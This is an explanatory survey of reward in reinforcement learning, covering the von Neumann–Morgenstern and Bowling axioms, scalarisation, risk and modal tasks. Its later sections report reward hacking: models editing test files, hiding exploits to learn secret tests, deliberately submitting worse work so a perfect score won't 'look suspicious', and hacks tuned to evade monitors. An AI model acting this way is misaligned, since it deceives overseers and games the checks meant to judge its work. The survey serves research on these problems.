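Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal by policies, because the agent then has little to work out. They start instead with outcomes, which they treat as *histories*, or sequences of observations and actions. A goal is a set of preferences between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to histories. A policy acting in an environment produces a lottery, and one policy is better than another if, from some point on, its lottery is always preferred.

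John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for such preferences in the 1940s:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, you prefer one of them or are indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C to one that gives B with probability p and otherwise C.
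- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

They proved that preferences satisfy all four if and only if we can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the preferred lottery always has the higher average utility. We can then use the change in utility after each step as the agent's reward, but that change may depend on the whole history.

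The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. Suppose the same step t comes before two different futures, A and B. The axiom requires the step to multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the step:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) (u(A) − u(B))

Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. The equation becomes

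u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This has the same form as the formula for the return, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward with such a discount expresses them. Because the discount can vary, the theorem covers episodic tasks, ordinary discounting and average reward. The revised version of their paper links to a formalisation of the theorem in Lean.

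They also give an efficient method for recovering the reward and discount from a person's preferences. If a step has a utility of 2 when it happens once and 3.8 when it happens twice, then 3.8 = 2 + 2γ, so its discount γ is 0.9.

The button task breaks the fifth axiom because the equation would require contradictory utilities. After pressing red on the left, the agent should press blue on the right, so blue on the right must have the higher utility. But after pressing blue on the left, it should press red on the right, so red on the right must have the higher utility.

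Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts just one of them. The two policies produce the same histories, so under Bowling and colleagues' definition the designer cannot prefer one to the other. Excluding this case matters little, because the agent behaves the same way under both policies.

### Goals that break the first four axioms

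Completeness requires a designer to compare every pair of outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. Someone might be unable to rank two outcomes and yet not be indifferent between them. A reward function cannot represent this, because it always gives one outcome a higher return than the other or gives both the same return.

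Transitivity can fail when a designer pools the preferences of several people, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The usual kind of reward model can match the first two results by scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C, but it then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. The best compromise gives all three answers the same score. Each person's ranking is consistent, and more data from the same people would not remove the cycle.

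A limit on an average violates both independence and continuity. In the section on penalties, an agent could follow a fast policy, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or a slow one, with a reward of 4 and no cost, and had to keep its expected cost at or below 1. Always going slow is better than always going fast, which exceeds the limit. By independence, replacing fast with slow in any mixture should then be an improvement. But going fast in a quarter of runs and slow in the rest meets the limit with an average reward of 5.5, while always going slow gives only 4.

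These preferences violate continuity. Suppose M is the mixture with a quarter of fast runs. M is better than slow, and slow is better than fast, so continuity requires some blend of M and fast to be exactly as good as slow. No such blend exists, because adding any amount of fast to M breaks the limit and makes the blend worse than slow, while adding none leaves M, which is better than slow.

The reward hypothesis is false as Sutton stated it if "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" includes ordinary limits on average cost. Bowling and colleagues' version still holds because it covers only goals that satisfy the axioms. One objection to this counterexample is that the preference is unstable. Suppose the agent draws a random number to choose its speed, and the result is to go fast. Its expected cost is now 4, so under the same limit it should go slow. An agent that reconsidered after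 every draw would never go fast. But a company that runs thousands of trips can reasonably limit its average cost, and one draw gives it no reason to change its mind.

People also violate independence in the *Allais paradox*. Many would rather have $1 million for certain than a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, the riskier option replaces an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million. Within each choice, the other 89% has the same outcome under both options, so no utility function fits both answers. Bowling and colleagues respond to such evidence by saying that people can behave irrationally even if their goals are rational.

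Independence also rules out a preference for randomness itself. If two actions are equally good, a coin toss between them must be equally good too. Yet designers often give agents a bonus for acting randomly. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) deals with this by applying the four axioms only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. It then derives a reward and a discount that depends on the state and action.

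Strict priorities violate continuity. If safety always comes before speed, a slow, safe trip is better than a fast one with any added risk of an accident, however small. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several components instead of one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework of this kind for MDPs with ranked objectives.

### Why weighted sums miss the middle

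Designers with several objectives usually combine them by *scalarisation*, most often with a weighted sum. Suppose a robot divides its help between two patients and has three possible plans. The benefits to the two patients are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). These are the weighted sums for three choices of weights:

| Weight on first patient | Weight on second patient | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) |
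|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If the weights add up to 1, the middle plan scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects the middle plan. Yet neither of the other plans is better for both patients, so all three are on the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. The middle plan is in a concave part of the front, below the straight line between the two extremes.

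Tossing a coin between the two extreme plans gives each patient 5 on average, so there is no reason to want the middle plan if only averages matter. But every toss leaves one patient with nothing, so tossing a coin doesn't work if every run must be balanced.

A single number can still express that requirement, as long as it is not a weighted sum. The designer can set the reward to the smaller of the two benefits, which is 4 for the middle plan and 0 for either extreme, so the coin flip averages 0. This works because each plan's benefits arrive all at once. If the robot gives help one unit at a time, a unit for the first patient raises the smaller total only when that patient is behind. The right reward for a step then depends on the help given so far, so the reward is not Markov.

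A rule can rank policies by their expected returns on several Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

The reason is again that a policy's return is linear in how often it uses each state-action pair. If two policies have the same expected return on every objective, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns. A linear function always does this only if it is a weighted sum of the original returns, possibly plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which reaches a similar conclusion about combining a group's preferences.

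Except in trivial cases, their condition excludes strict priorities, limits, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising the lowest of several expected returns. It applies to the ranking of all policies, which Skalse and Abate consider the right test because training rarely finds the best one. Selecting the best policy is easier than ranking them all. In a finite MDP, a large enough weight on safety makes the safest available policy rank first, much like the minmax penalty described earlier. But with any finite weight, some policy that is almost always safe and much faster will rank above a slow, perfectly safe one.

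### Tests of scalarisation

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how many trade-offs different methods find. In their first task, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures are further away. The two objectives are to find valuable treasure and to keep the trip short. The ten optimal trade-offs form a concave front.

Q-learning with a weighted sum, run with 11 pairs of weights, found two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the furthest. A second version used *Chebyshev* scalarisation, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. In the example of the two patients, if the ideal is (10, 10) and both weights are 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for each extreme plan and 3 for the middle one, so this method can select the middle plan. In the experiment, however, it found only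 three trade-offs. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs for each action instead of a single score, found nine.

The weighted sum's failure is less serious if only averages matter. The discounted results for the two extreme treasures were (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), so choosing between them by coin toss averages about (9.8, −4.8). That average beats one of the intermediate trade-offs, (6.78, −7.46), on both objectives. The weighted sum scored 97% of the maximum on a common measure of how much of the front a method covers.

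In the second task, which had three objectives and an unknown front, the weighted sum found more trade-offs than Chebyshev scalarisation and covered more of the front. Pareto Q-learning could not run because there were too many state-action pairs for its tables. A method may therefore fail to find a trade-off that it can represent.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, apply the case against weighted sums to language models. They argue that a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious safety violation, and recommend strict priorities or limits for the most important requirements. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the responses from four models handled the difficulty properly. This is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show that training on a single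 reward causes it, because they did not compare models trained on one reward with models trained on several.

### Risk

An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a certain return of 5 and a gamble that returns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble averages 5.5, so the agent takes it, but many people would take the 5. Economists usually describe such caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root of the return. The certain option then has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66. This preference satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

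This utility is hard to divide into rewards for each step. Without discounting, the first unit of reward raises the square root from 0 to 1, but a unit that arrives after 100 others raises it by only 0.05. The same step therefore adds different amounts of utility after different histories, which violates the fifth axiom. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards have the same discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank every conceivable trajectory in the same way, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rules out all the standard risk-averse utilities. The restriction disappears in an environment where each state can be reached in only one way, because the state then determines the history.

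The proof assumes a fixed discount factor. If the discount can vary, as in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, rewards can express at least one form of risk aversion. Suppose that rewards are never negative and the designer wants to maximise the average of 1 − 2⁻ᴳ, where G is the undiscounted total reward. The designer can replace each reward r with 1 − 2⁻ʳ and discount everything after that step by a factor of 2⁻ʳ. Two steps with original rewards of 1 then give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which equals 1 − 2⁻².

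Another way to discourage risk is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average return. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. This second policy is best if the multiple is above 2, but the agent has to remember the first reward to follow it.

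Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to a violation of the fifth axiom and repair it by adding the first reward to the state. A Markov reward can then select the best policy. But penalising variance also violates the independence axiom, and adding memory to the state cannot repair that. Suppose the score is the mean minus the variance. A certain 6 is better than a certain 4, but a coin toss between 6 and 0 scores 3 − 9 = −6, while one between 4 and 0 scores 2 − 4 = −2. Here the violation is a fault in the goal, because the designer would turn down a bigger prize with the same chance of winning.

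*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies goals that depend on the full distribution of returns, and uses the five axioms to work out which of these goals are equivalent to an expected utility.

### Tasks about what is possible

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, not only what it does. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can satisfy without ever returning.

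Suppose two buildings have the same corridor, but its door locks behind the agent only in the first. Entering the corridor violates the instruction only in that building, so a reward that depends on the agent's position and action would have to penalise the same step in one building and not in the other. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly, but that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the task does not really depend on what is possible.

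They argue that expressing the task separately in each environment is not good enough. The designer would have to list every state from which the agent can get back, and reinforcement learning is meant to work in environments that nobody has mapped. The side-effect penalties described earlier avoid this by estimating, from a model or learned values, what the agent could still achieve. The designer specifies how to calculate the penalty, and its size in each state depends on the environment.

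Modal tasks can also make behaviour more robust. A robot trained in an imperfect simulator may be safer if it avoids not only accidents but also states that could quickly lead to one, because the simulator may underestimate the risk.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. People often confuse this claim with the reward hypothesis. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. AlphaZero received a reward only for winning or losing at Go, yet it discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence.

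Sutton co-wrote *Reward is enough*, but the paper distinguishes its hypothesis from the reward hypothesis. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, while the paper's hypothesis is about which abilities emerge from pursuing a single reward, so a goal that no reward can express is not a counterexample to the latter. Silver and colleagues also write that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. Skalse and Abate proved that this is impossible for Markov rewards with a fixed discount, but *Reward is enough* allows the environment to depend on the whole history, so the reward need not be Markov.

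Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent agents need several separate rewards. They accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but doubt that it accounts for the full complexity of social behaviour and human language. They note that weighted sums of rewards miss some trade-offs and cannot express strict priorities. Silver and colleagues had described multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising a scalar. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

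Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours, so animals have separate systems for them. The value of food also changes with how hungry the animal is. This is weaker evidence against Silver and colleagues, because a single reward can depend on the animal's state. Vamplew and colleagues also describe evolution as having one objective, reproduction, yet it produced animals with many drives. They allow that an artificial agent with one reward might also develop internal rewards, but think it more practical to build in several from the start.

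Their argument about design is stronger. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm, and the right balance may change. If the car has learned about each objective separately, its operators can change the balance without retraining it from the beginning. They can also see which objective it sacrificed in a bad decision, which they couldn't learn from an agent trained only on the total reward.

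Vamplew and colleagues also raise a safety concern. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects and goes on to develop tools, persuade people to help and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Separate objectives would let people include safety explicitly and review the trade-offs, but Vamplew and colleagues admit that this may not keep a superhuman agent under control.

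Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects reward maximisation as an explanation of abilities such as language and social intelligence, and traces the idea to behaviourism and to economists' picture of people as maximisers of gain. *Three Dogmas*, whose three authors all worked on *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, is milder. It encourages researchers to keep using rewards but to know what the five axioms exclude, and suggests considering other ways of describing goals, such as constraints and logical formulas.

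### Adding memory to the state

Many of the failures above disappear if the state includes more of the past. In the button task, the designer can add the last button pressed to the state and pay 1 whenever the agent presses the other colour. For the instruction to cross a grid in one direction, the state has to include the direction of the first move. For the two patients it has to include the help each has received so far. Memory helps with some kinds of goal more than others:

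| Goal | Axiom it breaks | Does memory repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Press different buttons in two rooms | fifth | yes, with the last button |
| Make the smaller of two totals as large as possible in every run | fifth | yes, with both totals |
| Maximise the average square root of total reward | fifth | yes, with the total so far |
| Keep an average cost below a limit | independence and continuity | no, though a multiplier in the state can produce the right long-run average |
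| Put safety strictly before speed | continuity | no, though a large weight can select the right best policy |
| Follow majority preferences that form a cycle | transitivity | no |
| Leave some outcomes unranked | completeness | no |

If preferences satisfy the first four axioms, a reward that depends on the complete history can always express them, because the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four combinations per step and about 1.1 trillion different histories of 20 steps. An agent that stores its value estimates in a table would almost never see the same history twice, so it could not learn from repetition. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards.

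A good summary of the past needs far fewer states than the full history. Remembering the first direction on a 25-cell grid gives at most 125 states, because each cell can be combined with one of four directions or with no move yet. Two running totals, each from 0 to 100, multiply the number of states by 10,201. That is a lot for a table, though a neural network may generalise across them. The designer has to know which facts matter, and the agent must have access to them, or its state is no longer Markov.

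*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that expressiveness is only one way to judge a language for goals. Markov rewards became standard largely because they work with dynamic programming and the many planning and learning methods built on it. A richer description of a goal may be closer to what the designer wants and still produce worse behaviour if the agent cannot learn to achieve it.

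## Why do agents earn high reward without doing what was intended?

Even when a single numerical reward could express the designer's goal, the designer may choose a different one, or the agent may learn the wrong thing from the correct one. Sutton and Barto warn that agents can "discover unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward", some of them dangerous. An unexpected solution can also be better than any the designer had thought of. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent obtains high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

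### Four causes

The reward may leave out something the designer cares about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The reward was the game's score, which rises when the boat picks up power-ups. The agent learned to spin in circles collecting them and ignored the race. The reward for the simulated bicycle that rode in circles had a similar fault.

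The agent may also change the process that computes the reward, which is called *reward tampering*. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two language models to write code and rewarded them when the code passed a set of tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models learned to edit the files containing the tests. Sutton and Barto's rule puts the reward computation outside the agent, but here the computation depended on files the agent could rewrite. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects.

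A learned reward model can give high reward to behaviour that people did not intend. In 2017 OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, using a reward model based on people's choices between video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Such behaviour can be so rare before training that the reward model looks accurate on a random sample, but optimisation can then make it common.

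In the fourth case, called *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training. One agent received a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. Running right earned as much as going for the coin, and the agent learned to run right. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent can run past it and miss the reward too, so the fault shows up only in tests that differ from the training levels.

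### When is a simplified reward safe?

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under a *proxy*, the reward the agent actually receives. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a change that improves the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

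Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the pair of reward functions is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Leaving out the kitchen is safe because it is worth no more than either of the rooms the reward includes.

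This safety disappears if the robot can act at random:

| Plan | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Kitchen always, attic 99% of the time | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The last plan is nearly twice as good as the first but has a lower proxy return. The first two plans have the same proxy return although one is much better, so a tiny change to the better plan can give it the lower proxy return.

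The same argument works in any finite MDP because a policy's return is linear in how often it uses each state-action pair. If two rewards rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same return, then either they rank all policies in opposite orders or some policies tie under one reward but not under the other. In the second case, a small change in action probabilities can break the tie so that one return rises while the other falls. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies close to the best proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic, does not avoid this problem.

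For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and ranks some policies above others. This proxy may not be a *simplification*, which can turn differences between policies into ties but must keep every existing tie. In one problem with two states and two actions, any reward that makes three of the four deterministic policies tie makes all four tie.

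The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts every policy that is good but scores badly, including ones that training would never find. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. A hackable proxy can also have the same best policy as the true reward. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the robot earns 1 for each room. The proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, but a robot that maximises it will clean the whole house. The theorem therefore shows that a simplified reward is rarely guaranteed to be unhackable, and experiments are needed to measure how often hacking occurs.

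In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues built nine imperfect proxy rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than weaker ones, and true reward sometimes fell suddenly and sharply as capability increased. A reward that shows no problems when tested with a small agent may therefore still cause them with a larger one.

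### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem for learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

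They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

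The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

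The gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the formulas describe disagreement between two models. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Reasoning models and coding agents

Models have also found ways around checks on code and mathematics, which were supposed to be harder to exploit than a reward model. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference was partly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set.

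Højmark and colleagues summarise several later reports, including METR's finding in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than it had recorded for any other public model with the same agent software. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos described a model that accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

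Models do not always write down such reasoning. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In two versions of o3 from the middle of its training, 39% to 42% of runs ended with an action aimed at the grader. Højmark and colleagues designed those tests to bring out such behaviour, so the figures do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. These rates cannot be compared directly, because the tasks and methods of detection differ.

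*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested models in four games with built-in flaws, one of which allowed reward tampering. The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to look for them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such behaviour as routine in current models. Its examples include writing the expected test results directly into the code and playing down problems. It also calls this misalignment "somewhat incoherent", which leaves open whether it comes from one motive or many separate tricks.

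### Is reward the agent's goal?

Alexander Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that reward shapes an agent's behaviour but does not necessarily become the agent's goal. In REINFORCE, for example, the return determines how much the parameters change, but the policy receives only the state as input. A high return strengthens whatever computation led to the action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot that has learned to grab rubbish when it sees some near the centre of its view. The robot can earn plenty of reward this way without representing reward.

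On this view, an agent won't necessarily try to seize control of its reward just because doing so would bring the highest return. Training strengthens only the actions an agent takes, so one that never tampers with its reward doesn't learn to. Similarly, the greedy can-collecting robot kept waiting and never learned that recharging was better.

Turner's argument shows that training on reward does not by itself make reward the goal, but it doesn't rule out a system that learns to pursue reward. A language model's training data includes text about reinforcement learning, and its prompt may include the tests that will score its code. The model can therefore reason about what will score well, and training can strengthen that reasoning when it leads to a high score.

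### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please the grader behaves identically to one that tries to help the user whenever the grader and the user want the same thing.

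The researchers therefore trained a copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set of documents showed an AI acting on these preferences. If each copy then tends to write in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the original model is probably following the grader rather than the user.

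The documents had to give the two parties opposite preferences because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models had assumed the others agreed. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on average.

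They then applied it to four versions of o3, all without safety training, from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

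Another experiment pitted honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its work. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
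|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it saw any documents, so its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, about falsifying records, had similar results.

Højmark and colleagues also tested Redwood's two reward-hacking models. Training that led gpt-oss-120b to edit its tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than test editing.

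These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but they do not show that reward was the models' final goal. A model might please its grader to protect some other goal, and the method cannot distinguish that from seeking reward for its own sake. The trend also comes from a single run of one model family and mostly from short coding tasks.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji independently tried to reproduce the effect by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiable rewards, but did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the method needs more adjustment.

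Released models have also had safety training, which the tested versions of o3 had not. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the study, thinks this is why Claude models behave better in tests than o3's intermediate versions. He expects that an early version of Claude would behave much like those versions of o3 if it were allowed to reward hack and had no safety training.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

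Reasoning about the grader can help with many kinds of task, unlike a trick that works in only one game. Suppose a model starts with a separate habit for each kind of task, and reasoning about the grader is a thousandth as common as each habit. Each of the 1,000 training updates multiplies the strength of both the relevant habit and the reasoning about the grader by 1.01.

With only one kind of task, the habit and the reasoning about the grader grow by the same factor, so the reasoning stays a thousandth as strong as the habit. With ten kinds, each habit gets 100 updates and grows by a factor of 2.7. The reasoning gets all 1,000 updates and grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it ends up nearly eight times as strong as each habit. This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one task carries over fully to the others.

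*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

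Doing what the user intends also earns high reward in many environments, so variety alone does not favour agents that try to satisfy the grader over agents that try to do what the user wants. Agents that try to satisfy the grader have the advantage when a behaviour scores well but is not what the user wanted. Neither the framework nor the toy model shows how common such cases are in real training, or which motives a particular released model has.

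Researchers also disagree about what kind of motive would spread. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a family of motives centred on doing well in training. It argues that training may favour these over *scheming*, in which a model seeks reward only to serve a hidden long-term goal, because scheming needs an extra step of reasoning that training may never use.

### Better checks

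METR's figures for o3 suggest that hiding the scoring code helps, but the two sets of tasks differed in other ways, and GPT-5.6 Sol later tried to uncover hidden tests. Keeping test files where the agent cannot edit them prevents the kind of tampering in Redwood's experiment, but the agent can still write a program that works only on the tested cases.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When each investigation received its own score, the auditor learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model instead, which was harder to exploit. They also made half of the training targets harmless to discourage false alarms. The resulting auditor scored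 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its score for audit quality was 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can make the remaining hacks harder to detect. Suppose an undetected hack earns a reward of 1, a detected one earns −1, and honest work earns 0.5 on average. If the monitor catches an obvious hack 90% of the time, that hack earns −0.8 on average. A subtle hack that it catches 10% of the time earns 0.8 on average. Training then favours the subtle hack over honest work, and the number of detected hacks falls even if the model cheats as often as before.

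*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) describes a method meant to stop models from earning reward in unintended ways. When a monitor detects such a hack, the resulting update changes only a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. This prevented hacks, including some the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the task. The researchers have so far tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

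### Several reward models and limits on optimisation

Another approach is to train several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 5, 5 and 4, and another answer 9, 9 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, but a cautious rule that compares the lowest scores would choose the first. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) tested rules of this kind in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. With best-of-n, the cautious rules almost eliminated the late fall in the gold score and improved final performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

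An ensemble of reward models works only if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the reward models can share the same error. If people mistake a hand in front of an object for a grasp, models trained on their choices will probably all make the same mistake.

A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimises, for example by using a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the highest-scoring 10% of actions that a trusted policy would take, instead of choosing the action with the highest score. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If that policy causes a disaster once in 100,000 attempts, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000, however wrong the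 score is. The drawback is that the same limit applies to rare but excellent actions.

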